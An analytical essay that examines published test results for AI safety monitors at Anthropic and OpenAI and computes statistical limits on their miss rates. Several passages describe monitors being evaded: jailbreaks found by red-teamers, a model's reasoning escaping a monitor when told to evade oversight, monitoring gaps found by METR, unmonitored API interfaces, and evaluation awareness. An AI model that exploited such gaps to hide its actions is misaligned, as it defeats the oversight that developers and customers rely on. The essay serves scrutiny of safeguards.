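Anthropic and OpenAI publish test results for the monitors on their most capable models. The monitors were fixed before testing, so the results could at best support a calibration-conditional guarantee for dangerous items like those in the test. To calculate the limit on the miss rate, a customer needs the number of misses, the number of independent dangerous examples, and the rule for what counts as one. The companies often leave out at least one of these.

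### One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts

Anthropic uses monitors called Constitutional Classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe reads the model's activations during every exchange and sends the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a second classifier. The system then uses a weighted sum of the two scores to decide whether to block.

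Testers looked for jailbreaks that would work on eight target questions. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got detailed answers to more than five of the eight. An answer counted as detailed if an automated grader scored it at least half as high as an answer from a model without safeguards. In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, the testers found one such attack, or 0.005 per thousand attempts.

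If the attempts were independent, the number of vulnerabilities found would follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. When the expected number is v, the chance of finding at most one is (1 + v) × exp(−v), which falls to 5% at v = 4.74. Dividing 4.74 by 198,000 attempts gives an upper limit of 0.024 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts at 95% confidence, almost five times the observed rate.

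Cunningham and colleagues also tested three earlier designs. The previous generation scored prompts and replies separately, the exchange classifier scored each reply together with its prompt, and the two-stage cascade put a cheaper classifier in front. The last column applies the same Poisson calculation to each:

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per thousand attempts | Upper limit, 95% confidence |
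|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.030 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.024 |

The production version has the lowest observed rate, but the two-stage cascade has the lowest upper limit because testers attacked it nearly three times as often. Even the comparison with the previous generation is weak. If the two systems were equally robust, there would still be about a 15% chance that the production version had at most one of their 14 combined vulnerabilities. The only successful attack on the production version took 30 hours, which Cunningham and colleagues note is longer than the quickest successful attack on any other system, but the quickest of 13 attacks will usually be faster than a single one.

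These limits are too optimistic, because the attempts were not independent. The testers made about 114 attempts per hour, so most were presumably small variations on an idea one person was pursuing, and such variations tend to fail together. The number of independent trials is probably closer to the number of testers. If 50 people had taken part (an invented number) and one had succeeded, the 95% upper limit on the share of such people who would succeed would be 9.1%.

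The result also depends on who the testers were. In the bounty programme for the two-stage cascade, nobody found a jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions in the required detail. Expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The figure of one in 198,000 would not be a miss rate even if the testers were a perfect sample. A miss rate is the share of the model's harmful answers that the monitor fails to catch. The numerator here counts strategies rather than individual missed answers, and includes only strategies that got at least six harmful answers past the system. The denominator counts everything the testers sent, including any attempts the model itself refused, so it doesn't show how many harmful answers the model produced for the monitor to catch.

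### Figures closer to a miss rate

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. If every attack that beat the classifiers would also have beaten the unguarded model, the classifiers missed 4.4/86, or about 5%, of the attacks that would have succeeded without them. This miss rate is per attack attempt and describes the mix of attacks in that test.

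Cunningham and colleagues ran a similar test of the newer components on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to get information about weapons. None of these testers' exchanges had been used in training. Used alone, the best linear probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. If that is a share of all 7,000 exchanges, about 98 attacks succeeded, and the 95% upper limit, assuming independent exchanges, would be 1.7%. The miss rate would be higher than the success rate, because it excludes attacks that failed because the model refused.

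In the same test, combining the probe with a second classifier worked better than either alone. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each combination on the test set, so the result looks somewhat better than it would on fresh attacks. This bias is probably small, since simply averaging the two scores did almost as well.

### A refusal rate on ordinary traffic

Anthropic ran the production version on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from December 1, 2025. This was a "shadow deployment", meaning the system scored traffic without acting on it. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's summary describes this as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper's figure covers all production queries. Since almost all queries are harmless, the false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.05% in either case.

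The 0.05% refusal rate does not measure how many dangerous queries the monitor misses. A monitor that flagged one query in 2,000 at random would have the same refusal rate, and it would miss 99.95% of dangerous queries.

Most of the thresholds in the paper were also set using harmless traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For the first stage of the two-stage cascade, they instead chose a threshold that flagged "the vast majority" of attacks from internal testing. If the paper gave the percentage flagged and the number of independent attacks, that choice could support a guarantee like the binomial bound's, though only for the first stage.

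The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the 0.38% rate in its first paper on these classifiers. In the newer paper's own comparison, the previous generation refused 0.073% of production queries, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade refused fewer queries than the production version, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but the production version's main advantage over them is its lower cost.

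### OpenAI's recall figures

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, gives recall for the monitors that look for biological and cybersecurity misuse. A fast classifier first decides whether a message concerns either subject. If it does, a second model, trained to reason about OpenAI's policy, decides whether to block it. The card gives these figures for the two stages together:

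| | Prompts | Generations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The overall miss rates are therefore 5.2% for biology and 19.4% for cybersecurity. OpenAI measured both stages together, which is useful because the second stage never receives what the first lets through.

The test examples came from three sources: borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations that OpenAI's investigators wanted the system to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour that OpenAI had not seen in use. Subject experts and employees checked the examples. OpenAI doesn't give the number of examples or a confidence interval for the recall figures. A recall of 94.8% could mean 5 misses in 96 examples, which supports an upper limit of 10.6% on the miss rate at 95% confidence, or 52 misses in 1,000, which supports a limit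 of 6.5%.

Even if the sample size were known, the limit would hold only for this mixture of sources. The monitor may catch a far larger share of the synthetic examples than of the real ones, and a separate miss rate for each source would show any such difference.

The cybersecurity figures also suggest that the monitor's errors are strongly linked. Suppose all three columns describe the same conversations, and a flag on either the prompt or the generation counts as an overall catch. If the two kinds of miss were independent, the monitor would miss both in 25.1% × 20.2% of conversations, or 5.1%. The reported overall miss rate is 19.4%, barely lower than the 20.2% for generations alone. Under these assumptions, checking the prompt catches almost nothing that checking the generation misses. For biology, independence would give 1.3%, but the reported figure is 5.2%.

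OpenAI describes the monitor tests as challenging. Elsewhere in the card, it warns that the model's error rates on deliberately difficult prompts, measured without its safeguards, are not representative of average production traffic. The same caution applies to the monitor, so its miss rate on ordinary misuse may well be below 19.4%. This is less reassuring for customers worried about skilled attackers, who will look for cases harder than those in the test.

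Testers from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity tasks in every round of testing, often within hours, and these appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI had given the testers the exact policy wording, the monitor's reasoning and live feedback on its verdicts, none of which a real attacker would have. OpenAI then worked to block the reported jailbreaks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

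OpenAI also searched for jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 GPU-hours. With the best jailbreak it found, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, without safeguards, 10.0% with them, and 0% after OpenAI added further protections. The 0% result shows that the added protections worked against the attack they were made for. It can't be used to estimate the most often a new attack would succeed, just as a company can't test a monitor on the examples it used to repair it.

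### Better detection or more caution

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, describes a misuse-monitor test built from the same three kinds of example, and reports that the reasoning monitor performs comparably to the one for GPT-5.5. It also reports a test by an outside organisation, SecureBio, which measured the model and its safeguards together:

| | Requests meant for refusal that got through | Benign requests refused |
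|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 17.1% | 4.7% |

OpenAI calculates these percentages per request and gives no interval with them. A "soft" refusal, where a panel of models rates the reply as not really answering the question, counts as a refusal. The model's own refusals count as successes too, so the percentages aren't miss rates for the monitor.

Astra let through half as many harmful requests as GPT-5.6 Sol and refused nearly five times as many benign ones. Greater caution alone could explain both changes. If we assume that each system gives every request a single score and refuses those above a threshold, and that the scores of harmful and benign requests follow bell curves of equal width, the centres of the curves are 2.7 standard deviations apart for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.6 for Astra. Astra, the newer system, would then be no better at telling the two kinds of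 request apart. Real safeguards are more complicated than one score, so this doesn't rule out an improvement.

The Astra card does give intervals for some tests of how well the models resist fixed jailbreak prompts. For example, Astra resisted 91.5% of the cybersecurity attacks, with an interval from 88.4% to 94.4%. If these are 95% intervals, their widths match what roughly 370 independent prompts per category would give. OpenAI could calculate similar intervals for monitor recall from just the number of examples and the number of misses, which it must already have to calculate recall.

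### Fewer flags from a model that is harder to monitor

Companies also report how many flags a monitor raised, which differs from the share of dangerous items it caught. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra caused about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. How often the models actually misbehaved is unknown.

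The number of flags for real misbehaviour is the number of misbehaviours multiplied by the monitor's recall. The number of these flags would halve if Astra misbehaved half as often and recall stayed the same, or if Astra misbehaved just as often but recall fell from 80% to 40%.

The second possibility matters because Astra's written reasoning can be harder to monitor. Forkast reports that when testers told the model to evade oversight, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught roughly one case in ten, compared with an earlier figure of close to 100%. The deployed monitor also reads the agent's actions and the rest of the conversation, and there is no sign that the 54,000 simulated tasks included an instruction to evade it, so this result doesn't mean that it misses nine cases in ten. But the test does show that recall measured on one model can't be assumed to hold for another, or for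 a model that is trying to evade the monitor.

The GPT-5.6 card gives a similar figure for misuse, reporting that the new cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that the more conservative approach can hinder harmless users, so the tenfold increase includes an unknown mix of new catches and new false alarms.

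### Misses in real traffic

In March 2026, OpenAI stated that it could not yet confidently measure the false-negative rate (miss rate) of the monitor for its own coding agents on open-ended real-world traffic. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI thought this would take more targeted tests and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the system. The monitor had a perfect score on a test where an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI regarded that test as easier for the monitor than real use. The monitor had also found problems that would probably have gone unnoticed otherwise, which is good evidence that it is worth running but doesn't show how many problems it missed.

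OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming. The March statement called for this kind of work, but none of these methods removes the difficulty by itself. Only the audits sample real traffic without relying on somebody to notice the failure, and they need enormous samples when dangerous items are rare.

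For common kinds of harm, OpenAI already has a method that comes close to a representative test. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took a random sample of past text conversations from ChatGPT users who allow this use of their data, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and graded the replies automatically. It estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would violate its harassment policy. This is the model's rate with no monitor involved, but a million replies would contain about 86 violations, and if a monitor caught all 86, OpenAI could be 95% confident that the monitor's miss rate on harassment was at most 3.4%. This assumes the automatic grader finds violations reliably, and OpenAI warns that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. Help with a biological weapon is presumably so much rarer that the same sample might contain no examples.

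Real use can also reveal dangers that nobody had tested for, which a recall figure from before the release can't include. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks, which staff had begun to use on a limited scale. It failed in new ways that existing evaluations had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, says more generally that such "unknown unknowns" appear only once a model is exposed to the full range of real use.

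Companies sometimes test their safeguards against a past incident. In an update before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that, based on retrospective testing, it believed its production safeguards at the time would have prevented an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This may well be right, but one catch in one trial supports only an upper limit of 95% on the miss rate, at 95% confidence. OpenAI also didn't choose the incident at random. The Astra card cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

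OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) describes what tests, monitoring and adversarial audits can each reveal and where each falls short. It covers evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the monitor's recall on staged examples of misbehaviour may not carry over to real ones, however many examples the company stages.

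### Traffic that the monitor does not cover

A recall figure describes only the traffic a monitor reads. For Astra, OpenAI runs a monitor that looks for misaligned behaviour, such as an agent transferring sensitive data without permission, and can pause the conversation when it finds a serious problem. OpenAI doesn't apply this monitor to the Chat Completions API, a developer interface where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. A customer who uses only that interface gets no protection from the monitor, whatever its recall is elsewhere.

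Some requests through another interface, the Responses API, are only partly monitored. The monitor reads them and can send alerts, but it can't follow an agent's whole task or pause it automatically because the requests have no lasting label linking them into one conversation. Two customers with the same model and monitor can therefore have different miss rates per task because their software connects differently.

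The monitor also runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step. OpenAI states that the monitor may miss misaligned behaviour and that harmful actions can happen before it intervenes. A customer who wants to prevent harm would therefore need to know the share of cases that the monitor stops in time.

Monitoring inside the companies has also had gaps. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, published in October 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that two researchers, one from Redwood Research, found several ways for an agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. They also found that, when they began, the monitoring did not cover reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI has since extended it to all such runs for models at least as capable as Astra. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists an instance of unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access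 to sensitive resources among the topics in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report.

Gaps in what a monitor reads can cause more misses than its errors on what it does read. If a monitor reads 90% of agents' work and catches 95% of the dangerous items there, it misses 14.5% of all dangerous items, assuming they are equally common in the unread 10%. The true figure would be higher if an agent were trying to avoid detection, because it would prefer the unread part.

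### What companies withhold, and who sees it

Companies have a good reason to keep some details of their monitors secret, because an attacker who knows the threshold, the exact policy wording or which attacks got through needs less searching to find a way past the monitor. For example, in tests of GPT-5.6, UK AISI had access to the policy and live verdicts, and it found jailbreaks within hours. OpenAI says this kind of access lets testers look for weak points far more systematically than an ordinary user could. Recall figures for narrow topics might also help an attacker by showing where the monitor is weakest.

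This argument is much weaker for the size of a test set, the unit being counted or a confidence interval. An attacker who learns that a company tested 400 prompts instead of 4,000 knows how precise the result is, but not how to write a prompt that gets through. Learning that the examples came from 40 testers, and how many came from each, wouldn't teach the attacker that either.

Outside reviewers can check material that the public doesn't see. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared an unredacted version of its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work. METR found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, and suggested more analysis in some places. Customers can learn from this kind of review whether a company's summary is fair, without the details being revealed to attackers.

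METR reached a less favourable view in October 2026, when it reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's later risk report. Its best guess was still that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the safeguards or the alignment training. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A customer who had only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitor. METR's conclusion concerns overall risk and doesn't include a miss rate.

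### Legal duties on accuracy and testing

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, forbids companies that train the largest AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage that risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include help with a biological weapon, so a claim about how often a monitor misses such help could fall under the law. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to a million dollars per violation from the largest developers.

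The law doesn't prescribe sample sizes, intervals or any particular kind of guarantee. It also exempts statements a company made in good faith if they were reasonable in the circumstances. A figure such as "the monitor misses 5%" could accurately describe a test result and still mislead a customer who takes it as an upper limit on the miss rate in their own deployment. Whether a court would find the figure materially misleading would presumably depend on what the company wrote around it.

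SB 53 lets companies redact the required documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals more directly with the quality of tests. It is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign its safety and security chapter commit to rigorously evaluating models that pose systemic risks. The results should be sound within the test, informative about behaviour outside it, and reproducible. For a monitor's recall, meeting the first requirement depends on the number of independent examples and the quality of the labels, and meeting the second depends on whether the examples resemble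 the monitor's inputs in use. Signatories report to the EU's AI Office and may publish only a summary with sensitive details removed, so a company could meet this standard without its customers seeing the sample size.
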